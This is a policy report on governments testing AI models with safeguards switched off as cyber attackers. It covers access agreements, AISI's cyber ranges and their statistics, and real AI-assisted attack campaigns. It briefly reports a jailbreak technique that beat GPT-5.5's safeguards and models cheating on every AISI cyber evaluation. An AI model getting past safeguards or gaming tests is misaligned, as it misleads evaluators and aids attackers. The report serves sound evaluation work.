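When none of these substitutes will do, the main reason to use an unrestricted model is that refusals hide ability. When AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. Had they left them on, an American model might have scored below Kimi K3 only because it refused, and readers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which was more dangerous. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of error a false negative, meaning that the model has a dangerous ability but the test misses it. Testers can often tell a refusal from a failure by reading the model's written reasoning, so they would know that a score was too low, but not by how much.

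Supporters also point out that real attackers may face no safeguards. Attackers who run their own models currently have weaker ones than the best closed model, but they will soon have models as capable as today's best, and a large department may need more than six months to replace a vulnerable system. This is a good reason to test with the best closed model now, but it doesn't justify neglecting ordinary faults, which attackers can exploit without a frontier model.

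Governments can add knowledge that companies lack. An intelligence agency may know which equipment a hostile group has been studying and be unable to tell a commercial developer. CAISI's agreements allow for this by supporting tests in classified settings, with evaluators from across the government, according to NIST. Officials with the right clearance should write the scenarios for such tests, but secrecy alone doesn't mean the model needs its safeguards off. A secret scenario requires that only when it involves an attack on a network, because it will then include many requests that a developer's filters are meant to block. A secret scenario about diplomacy may rarely trigger the filters.

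Critics are right that an unrestricted test does not describe the product the public can buy, and the best answer is to test both versions. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Claude Mythos 5.1 will do work for vetted researchers that Fable blocks, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Comparing their results on the same task shows roughly what the restrictions achieve. An official who has only one of the two results should at least not let anyone quote it as though it were the other.

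The charge of exaggeration is harder to settle. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an argument Lambert had made a few weeks earlier, in reply to commentators who predicted disaster if criminals got a model like Claude Mythos. Lambert had argued that GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone could download, had reached that level, and that more than a month later there was little public sign of harm. A rush of newly disclosed flaws in widely used software followed, which people in the industry called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and wasn't sure that "fine" had been the right word for what was coming.

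The evidence since then has favoured the pessimists. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The number of reports is an imperfect measure because it also rises when victims start looking for signs of AI, but a jump of that size is hard to explain that way alone.

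Part of Lambert's objection still holds. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on the Firefox browser, but, as Lambert notes, an attacker would still have to get victims to visit the right website. Finding a flaw is one of several steps in an attack, and a range can hide the others by supplying them. "The Last Ones", for example, gives the model initial access and contains a route that its designers put there on purpose. A report that lists what the range supplied will exaggerate the model's abilities much less than one that gives only the score.

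The last objection is that the test is itself dangerous, as AISI's incident of July 2026 showed. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can switch filters off and study where the filters fail end up with notes that would be valuable to an attacker, and that a dishonest evaluator could use an unrestricted model for their own attack. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire, and recording what they do.

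An unrestricted test can still cause accidents when criminals can already download a similar model, though some officials may argue that the test then adds no danger. That is a fairly good answer to the worry about leaks, but the harm an agent can do by accident depends on what the testers have connected it to, not on who else has the model.

The case for an unrestricted model is strongest when a government needs to know the upper limit of a model's ability before attackers have it, and can keep the test away from real networks. The case is weak when the aim is to find ordinary faults, and weaker still when the aim is to learn about intentions.

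### Getting hold of the model

No country's testers can count on getting an unrestricted frontier model, because access depends mostly on voluntary agreements with companies. The American arrangements are the broadest. CAISI's three agreements of May 2026 added to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, and by then the centre had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder. ExecutiveGov reports that the government had renegotiated the earlier agreements to match directives from the Commerce Secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover testing both before and after release. NIST says only that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

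#### The European code

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, along with information about them and time to test them. Charnock and colleagues complain that the code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice. It may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative.

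If regulators accepted the researchers' proposed reading of the code, evaluators could reasonably ask for a less-restricted version of a model as a matter of routine. The researchers divide access into three depths. The shallowest is black-box access, which lets evaluators send requests to a model and read its answers but not look inside it. The researchers count two things as black-box access that many companies would consider a large concession: a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch off the filters around a model. They match black-box access to "best practice", the least demanding of the code's standards. A company could dispute this interpretation.

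The code is more definite about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Companies have often allowed much less, and AISI had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, evaluators can run tests they already have but can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong, so they may miss a dangerous ability even if the safeguards are off.

The code is about assessing the risks of a company's own model. A European ministry that wants a model to attack its network would still have to negotiate for one.

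#### Mythos 5.1 and the order of testing

British testers had closer access than most until the autumn of 2026. In September 2025 Anthropic said that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, in configurations the public never saw, and had changed its defences because of their findings. But on 1 September 2026 it launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although it had given access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times, says this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

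Nobody has publicly confirmed the reason. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations because of the model's capabilities in cyber security and biology, but, as Ticong points out, it had limited Mythos 5 in the same way and still let AISI test that model. Between the two launches came the incident of July 2026, after which Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations. That may have played a part, though neither side has said so.

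Three weeks later the same thing happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior American official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy seems to delay AISI's access rather than block it. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, and by 12 October the Cabinet Office had announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models.

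Being second in the queue still has disadvantages. Before release, a developer can still change a model's safeguards in response to what testers find. Early access also gives defenders more time before open-weight models catch up, and a month is a large share of that four-to-seven-month lag.

#### Whether the law should guarantee access

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on goodwill. The government spent much of 2026 deciding whether to change that. *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (eWeek, 2026) reports that in July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but that he did not rule out legislation.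 In a letter of 23 September, after the loss of Mythos 5.1, Narayan (2026) said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The government may have gone further in October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that ministers had proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. In its own announcements, the government spoke more vaguely of exploring stronger protections through the bill.

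In November, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI safety rules, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee's main objection to the voluntary system is that it fails when it is most needed, because it can't ensure access before release or make a company act when the company and AISI disagree about a model's safety. At the end of the month, the Prime Minister said that independent experts should be able to check developers' work, perhaps from inside the laboratories. Yet *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, still described AISI's evaluations as something Britain was offering to companies.

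A statutory power would help, but it would not have settled September's disputes. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, and the committee concedes they are outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company that had promised the White House to wait would then have to delay its British launch, and AISI would still get access second. eWeek notes that a testing requirement would have to specify whether it covers the model alone or an agent with tools and network access. It would also have to specify the safeguards on the version tested, since a right to test the product on sale would not include access to an unrestricted version.

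Until the law changes, an official who needs a closed model should get the terms of access in writing before planning a test around it. The terms should cover which safeguards will be off, how long the testers can use the model, whether the same version will remain available for a repeat test, and who may see the results. An open-weight model is a sensible fallback if the company withdraws.

#### Authority and containment

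A red team needs consent from the owner of every computer it attacks, even when the company that owns the model has permitted its use. Gaining access to a computer without authority is a crime in Britain and most other countries, and a ministry's network usually includes machines that belong to suppliers. An open-weight model's licence may also impose conditions, so somebody should read it before the test.

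The official must then ask whether the agency can keep the model inside the test environment. An agency that can't cut the model off from the internet, or can't name the person who will stop the run, should go back to a simpler method. Experience alone doesn't guarantee that an agency can contain a model. AISI has been testing cyber models since 2023, and in October 2026 it was still reporting security changes and unfinished work.

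### Three cases

#### A ministry's network defences

Late in 2026, attackers struck the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions. The Prime Minister said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though investigations were continuing. He ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. A ministry might respond by asking for an unrestricted model to attack its own network.

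The organization's first difficulty is that it needs to know both where its weaknesses are and whether its staff would notice an attacker moving at machine speed. It doesn't need a hostile model to find and repair the weaknesses. It should begin with the kind of search that the government's pilots have already carried out, then repair what it finds.

To test its staff, the ministry does need an automated opponent, but not on the live network, where a mistake could stop people's payments. It can build a copy of the important systems, fill it with invented records and have its own security team defend it. Running an open-weight model against the copy would show how the team copes with what criminals can use today. If the team wins easily, the ministry may want to test it against the kind of model criminals might have next year, and ask AISI or a developer for a stronger model with its cyber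 filters off. By then it will have a contained copy of its network to run the model on, which many applicants for such a model could not offer. A human red team can separately check the live systems, including what the copy leaves out, such as how the help desk reacts to a convincing phone call.

A ministry that can't afford a faithful copy should spend its money on the human team.

#### A diplomatic crisis game

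A foreign ministry plans a game in which its officials face a hostile government over a disputed strait, and someone proposes using an AI model with no safeguards to play that government. The organisers should ask what the game is for. If they want to see how their officials handle a sudden ultimatum, the opponent only needs to be plausible and unpredictable, and a retired diplomat could play the role. A model becomes useful when they want to run the same crisis fifty times with small changes, which a retired diplomat is unlikely to agree to do.

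A released model given a hostile persona is normally enough, and the organisers can check this by testing it beforehand on the most extreme moves in the scenario. If the model refuses one of them, a human referee can make that move, or another released model may make it. The organisers have reason to look for a less restricted version only if refusals keep distorting play. Even that version needs no tools or network access, so it has little means of doing harm outside the game.

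The ministry may choose an open-weight model for secrecy alone, regardless of refusals or how the model compares with frontier models. A realistic scenario can reveal what the ministry knows about its rival and what it would concede, and the ministry may not want to send that to a company's servers. It can run an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

To learn what the rival government would do, the organisers would need separate evidence that the persona behaves like the real leadership. Without that evidence, the ministry should not use the game as a forecast, whichever model it chooses.

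#### A public chatbot's refusals

A tax authority is about to put a chatbot on its website and wants to know whether criminals could get it to help with fraud. The testers need the version the public will use, with the same filters, instructions and access to tax records.

Testers may want a hostile model to act as the attacker. A model can produce thousands of attempts to make a chatbot misbehave, far more than people can, and AISI has already automated part of this work in its research on safeguards. An ordinary model may refuse to write such attempts, so the attacker might need fewer restrictions. The target must keep all of its own, and the request for approval should specify which model it covers. Human testers should go first, because if they get past the target's safeguards within an hour, the test doesn't need a stronger attacker.

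An unrestricted copy of the target has one legitimate use, which is to assess after the main test how serious a failed refusal would be. Suppose an attacker gets past the refusals and asks for a scheme to obtain false refunds. If the unrestricted copy can produce only vague, useless advice, the failure is embarrassing but not urgent. If it produces a scheme that the authority's own investigators think would work, the launch should wait.

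## Unrestricted models as attackers in government cyber tests

Most of what the public knows about governments using unrestricted models as attackers comes from AISI's cyber ranges. The scores are easy to misread because they depend on where the model starts, what it has to reach, how much computing it may use and which safeguards are off. A model that fails a range can pass it if AISI changes one of these conditions.

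### How a range test works

AISI first tested cyber skills by questioning models in chat. It then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a vulnerable server to find hidden text. A computer can mark these, but they leave out much of what a real attacker does. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) complained that they usually ran on a single operating system, with a handful of machines that could all see one another, few false trails and hardly any realistic monitoring. Real attackers also spend a lot of time exploring and backtracking. Puzzle designers tend to omit this because human players find it boring, though models may struggle with it most.

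AISI found no existing range that quite suited it. Many were built to train people, so they covered one weakness at a time and gave the player few choices. Ghanem suspected that good ranges were scarce because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks. AISI built its own from virtual machines (software imitations of whole computers) so it could include Windows systems and put barriers between parts of the network.

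In a test, AISI gives the model a goal and a machine loaded with standard security tools. The model issues a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, with no human help, until it reaches the goal or uses up its token budget. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A long attack produces more text than a model can process at once, so the surrounding software condenses the earlier text.

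AISI's first ranges gave the model a foothold inside the network, so it never had to trick an employee or get past the outer defences. AISI allowed open internet access in the tests it described in August 2026, but switched the internet off for its December results. It disabled some safeguards for both sets of tests.

### The Last Ones

The model's goal on "The Last Ones" is to take sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the range's 32 steps into nine milestones. Counting steps lets AISI distinguish a model that nearly finished from one that got stuck at the start. But the steps may not be equally hard, so a model that completes 20 is not necessarily twice as good as one that completes 10.

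In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

AISI had superseded these scores by May. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure was little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. Test reports should therefore record the exact version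 of the model, whether it finished, and where it stopped if it didn't.

### What ten attempts can show

The May post also reports 3 successes in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, up from 2 in 10 earlier. Ten attempts are far too few to tell whether the model had improved.

A model that succeeds three times in ten may have a true success rate well above or below 30 per cent, just as a fair coin can easily land heads three times in ten. Wilson's method gives a range of plausible true rates. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the two ends of the range are:

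(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, the top line is 0.492 ± 0.343 and the bottom line is 1.384. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent. The same calculation for the other published results gives these intervals:

| Range | Model | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
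| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The spring results therefore can't show whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at this task. Even the jump from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The average number of steps is more informative because it also reflects the failed attempts.

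The intervals also reflect only chance variation between repeated attempts on one network. A model that always succeeds on Zero Energy might fail every attempt on a different network, and more runs on Zero Energy would not reveal that. An official with money for 20 more runs would often learn more by spending it on a second range.

For some decisions the exact success rate hardly matters, because one success shows that the attack is possible, at least for an attacker who isn't caught after the first failure. But before counting a successful run, someone has to read its record to check that the success was genuine. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

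### Computing budgets and cost

Testers used to set low limits on computing because older models soon stopped making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, found that models released from about November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

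Each time AISI doubled the token budget, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of five or six points per doubling. The next five or six points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the five or six after that another 100 million. On The Last Ones, where AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

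A low score may therefore reflect the tester's budget rather than the model's ability. AISI accepts this distortion on the short tasks it uses to track progress over time. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens on these tasks because, without the cap, the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate a trend. A ministry that wants to know how far an attacker could get should not use results from such capped tests.

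These tests cost little by government standards. At 50 million tokens, AISI's short tasks cost about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. Most of the expense comes from running many tasks many times.

Irregular suggests judging an attack by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A full-length attempt on The Last Ones with a Claude Opus model cost $85. If three in ten such attempts succeeded, each success would cost about $283. If the true success rate could be anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent, the cost per success could be anywhere from about $140 to $790. Even $790 is cheap for a criminal who expects a large ransom, so in this case the uncertainty would not change a defender's decision.

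Cost per success also helps testers choose a token budget. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is roughly what an economical attacker would spend. A hostile state may not care about saving money, so a test meant to represent one should allow a larger budget.

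### Zero Energy

By the spring, AISI could see that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that automatically looks for malicious activity.

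Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models had to find their own, and nobody could be sure beforehand that one existed. AISI gave them no guidance beyond the goal, which was administrative control of the Windows systems in the research area.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time. AISI cautioned that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

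*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports median figures from AISI's technical report. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Because both models succeeded every time, time and cost are the only published measures that separate them, and the newer model needed less than half as much of each.

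At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs would have failed under the 50-million-token limit that AISI had used for its short tasks.

Many news reports led with the quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test is a different task from passing it. A fair comparison would need skilled people to attack the same network.

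AISI thought the models' method was as notable as their success. Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. This matters for defenders who rely on recognising known attack methods, because a method that a model invents may not match anything in their records.

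#### The limits AISI reported

The most important limitation was a network configuration error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a well-built network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

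Other conditions made the attack easier. AISI turned off a set of Windows protections because they did not work well on the virtual machines its ranges run on. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, though GPT-6.2 Astra attacked it in November. No security team was watching, so the test could not show whether the models would escape detection or keep their access. The network was also smaller and tidier than most real ones.

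Some conditions made the test harder for the models. They had no internet access, which a real attacker would have, and a small network with no cloud systems or real users offers fewer ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve on it. That is reasonable for a network like this one, but the models might do worse if they had to gain initial access themselves and defenders were on duty. AISI has not yet published a test of either condition.

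The missing safeguards affect who could carry out the attack rather than whether it would work. After AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI released it with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber work and kept a more permissive version for a smaller group of approved users. Safeguards can fail, however. In the spring, AISI specialists testing GPT-5.5's safeguards found a single technique that drew prohibited content from the model for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, dig.watch reports. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

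Even with these limits, the NCSC thought the result serious enough to tell organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

### Two meanings of "hardened"

In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on work with OpenAI, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Three months later, AISI reported a seemingly conflicting result from a different test, in which the model beat a hardened network in every completed run.

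Both findings can be true because the targets were different. In Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, a model must achieve a specific security objective against real, current products, such as database software, browsers and mobile devices. Success may depend on finding a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about. Zero Energy is a whole network that AISI assembled from many products. The attacker there can look for weaknesses in how the products fit together, and needs only one combination that works.

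GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest category, "Elite". Irregular sorts the challenges by how hard it expects them to be, but GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges (39 per cent) than of the "Medium" ones (30 per cent). Irregular's account of one success gives an example of a target that is not "fully hardened". The model broke into part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off a protection that would normally have confined the damage, so the same attack would not have fully compromised an ordinary user's browser.

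| | Zero Energy | FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One simulated company network | Real software and hardware products |
| Planted weakness | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra's result | 11 of 11 completed runs | 86 of 226 challenges |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's result | No successes | 34 of 226 challenges |
| Better evidence of | Reliability on one network | Success across many different targets |

The computing budgets may also differ. Irregular does not state how much computing it allowed for each challenge, and the model might have scored higher with more.

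OpenAI's safety rules separate the two abilities in a similar way. They rate a model "Critical" for cyber security if it meets either of two tests. The first is finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Irregular's results mainly concern the first test, and GPT-6 Astra's failures there are evidence against the model meeting it. Zero Energy is relevant to the second, and AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate the Astra models as Critical. The models' original research fits the second test well, but their accidental head start makes it harder to argue that they carried out the attack from start to finish.

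Irregular's findings are more relevant to a ministry worried about a flaw in one widely used product, and AISI's to one worried about an intruder spreading through its network. Neither test shows whether a ministry's security staff would notice an intruder. Zero Energy had no staff watching for intruders, but Irregular included some small tasks on evading detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52 per cent of them on average and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51 per cent, so Astra was hardly any better at evading detection despite its large improvement at breaking in.

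## Checking an attacking model against real attackers

A test that counted only break-ins would have made GPT-6 Astra look much more dangerous than its predecessor, without showing that it was no better at hiding. Officials who want a model to stand in for a particular criminal gang or intelligence service have to check in which ways the model resembles that group.

### Four senses of fidelity

Fidelity in ability means the model can get about as far as the real group, in about the same time and with similar resources. Fidelity in methods means it gets there in a similar way. A model matches the group's aims if it goes after the same things, such as customer records or a minister's email. It matches the group's restraint if it holds back where the group would, because an action is too noisy, expensive or likely to bring retaliation.

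A model can be far more capable than the group it is meant to imitate and still be a poor copy of it. For example, an intelligence service might quietly read a ministry's email for two years using a few stolen passwords. A model told to take control of the same network might manage it in an afternoon by trying every machine it can reach, which the service would never do. If the ministry's security staff catch the model, that is very little evidence that they would catch the service. Missing the model is stronger evidence that they would miss the service, because staff who overlook a noisy intruder will probably overlook a quiet one too.

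Many tests don't need all four kinds of fidelity. Ability is enough when the question is whether anyone could take over a network. The other three matter when someone uses the result as evidence about a named group or about whether defenders would notice an attack.

### What attackers have done with AI so far

The best way to check an attacking model is to compare it with what investigators have seen real attackers do with AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a suspected state-sponsored group that used the company's Claude model to spy on organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while human operators assigned the tasks and supervised. That percentage measures the amount of work rather than its importance, since a person may choose the target in ten minutes and that choice may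 matter more than everything that follows.

That way of working has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026 by state-linked spies, criminals and political activists. In most of the cyber operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Some operators did more, including a Chinese-speaking group, two of them undergraduates, who built automated systems to look for software flaws but also took part in break-ins by hand. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group often gave their agents a general goal without understanding the victim's systems.

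Google's reports show that the human share of some tasks has shrunk quickly. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described an attack on a previously unknown flaw, the first such attack that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a later case in which a chatbot planned, built and ran a mass theft of passwords in under six hours, working from a simple prompt and a set of instruction files.

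In November, Google found a system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes it as an attack run by AI from end to end. Google, as quoted by Otto, claims only that the system found and exploited flaws without a human in the loop. Somebody still had to build the system and connect it to the models, and the victims suggest that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

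The FBI has concentrated on ARTEX, a free tool that directs AI agents through an intrusion. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the tool needs little human help once someone has set the objective, and that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. According to a further FBI notice in December, covered in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The notice named no victims and gave no number of incidents, so it can't show how common such attacks are.

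| Operation | What people did | What AI did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Assigned tasks and supervised | 80 to 90 per cent of tactical work | Anthropic |
| Russian espionage, reported September 2026 | Directed the operation and refined its automated workflows | Much of the work, from building tools to stealing data | Anthropic |
| Chinese-speaking group, reported September 2026 | Built the workflows, read their output and joined in some break-ins | Searched for flaws and surveyed targets, often unattended | Anthropic |
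| ShinyHunters affiliates, reported September 2026 | Set general goals and extorted victims | Explored networks, wrote scripts and ran them | Anthropic |
| Six-hour password theft, reported September 2026 | Supplied a prompt and instruction files | Planned, built and ran the campaign | ITPro |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Built the system and connected it to models | Found flaws, wrote exploits and launched them | Otto |
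| ARTEX attacks, reported November and December 2026 | Chose targets and supervised | Most stages, from reconnaissance to data theft | FBI, ThreatRoundup |

These attackers differ most in how much they care about staying hidden. Google found that the new attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). A model that is easy to detect on a range may therefore imitate a criminal using one of these tools quite well. It would be a poor imitation of the Russian group in Anthropic's report, whose agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The group also suppressed read receipts on hijacked WhatsApp accounts so that victims wouldn't notice anyone reading their messages. Google expects attacks with the newer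 tools to become stealthier too, so a comparison made today could soon be out of date.

Real attackers also tend to use cheaper models than testers do. On the ARTEX systems that investigators analysed, attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models' price, abilities and lack of visible safeguards. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. A test with the best closed model available therefore overstates what these attackers can do now.

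### Matching actions to known techniques

Testers can label each action in a model's log with the matching technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, then compare those techniques with the ones listed for a real group. This quickly reveals obvious mismatches, such as a model that never uses the group's usual way of breaking in, but it is much less informative when the lists agree.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mapped the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and scored each account's risk from 0 to 100. The espionage group from November 2025 scored 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

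The group stood out because its AI agent linked the steps together and decided for itself what to do next, which ATT&CK had no entry for. The correlation is weak partly because Anthropic's score counts how much the model contributed to the harm as well as the attacker's profile and the impact. But the problem is clear even without the score, since the group's operation was unusual although its list of techniques looked ordinary.

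The data also record only what attackers asked Claude to do, which may be a small part of an attack. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another inside a network, but other attackers may have done this by hand or with other software. A tester who overlooks this could wrongly judge a model unrealistic for moving between machines in a range, even though real intruders do this routinely.

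Developers can also start from the catalogue and build the attacker from it. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) presents a system in which language models turn a threat report into a plan, carry it out and recover when a step fails. Such a system should copy a group's published methods closely, so comparing its log with the same report would show only that it had followed its instructions. Its response to a failed step is harder to judge, because a threat report seldom records what the group would have tried instead.

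### Comparing a run with a documented campaign

A full account of a real campaign includes details that a list of techniques leaves out, such as the order and pace of events and when a person stepped in. Testers can compare these details with a model's log.

Pace is the easiest thing to measure and to misread, because a comparison is fair only if the attackers have similar starting points and face similar defences. Anthropic describes criminals who went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours. This doesn't show that the criminals were five times as skilled, because they could pick a weak victim and started with a working credential, while the model had no login details and had to attack a network that AISI had deliberately made difficult.

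Published campaigns are also a biased sample, because they include only the ones somebody caught. Google learned about exploit_agent from an exposed server, which a more careful operator would have secured. Anthropic sees only what attackers do with its own models, and it chose its most notable and novel cases for publication. Attackers in general may therefore be less noisy than the public record suggests. A ministry that tuned its model to match that record exactly would be practising against careless attackers, while the intelligence service reading its email might be more careful.

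### Comparing a run with human testers

If professional testers attack the same network as the model, with the same starting access and time limit, an official can tell whether the model's result is impressive or the network was easy. If the network also records alarms, the official can compare how many the model and the testers set off.

Published comparisons with humans often use weaker evidence than this. AISI's figure of 20 hours for a person to complete The Last Ones is an informed estimate, so anyone who uses it to claim that a model is faster than an expert is comparing a measured time with an estimated one.

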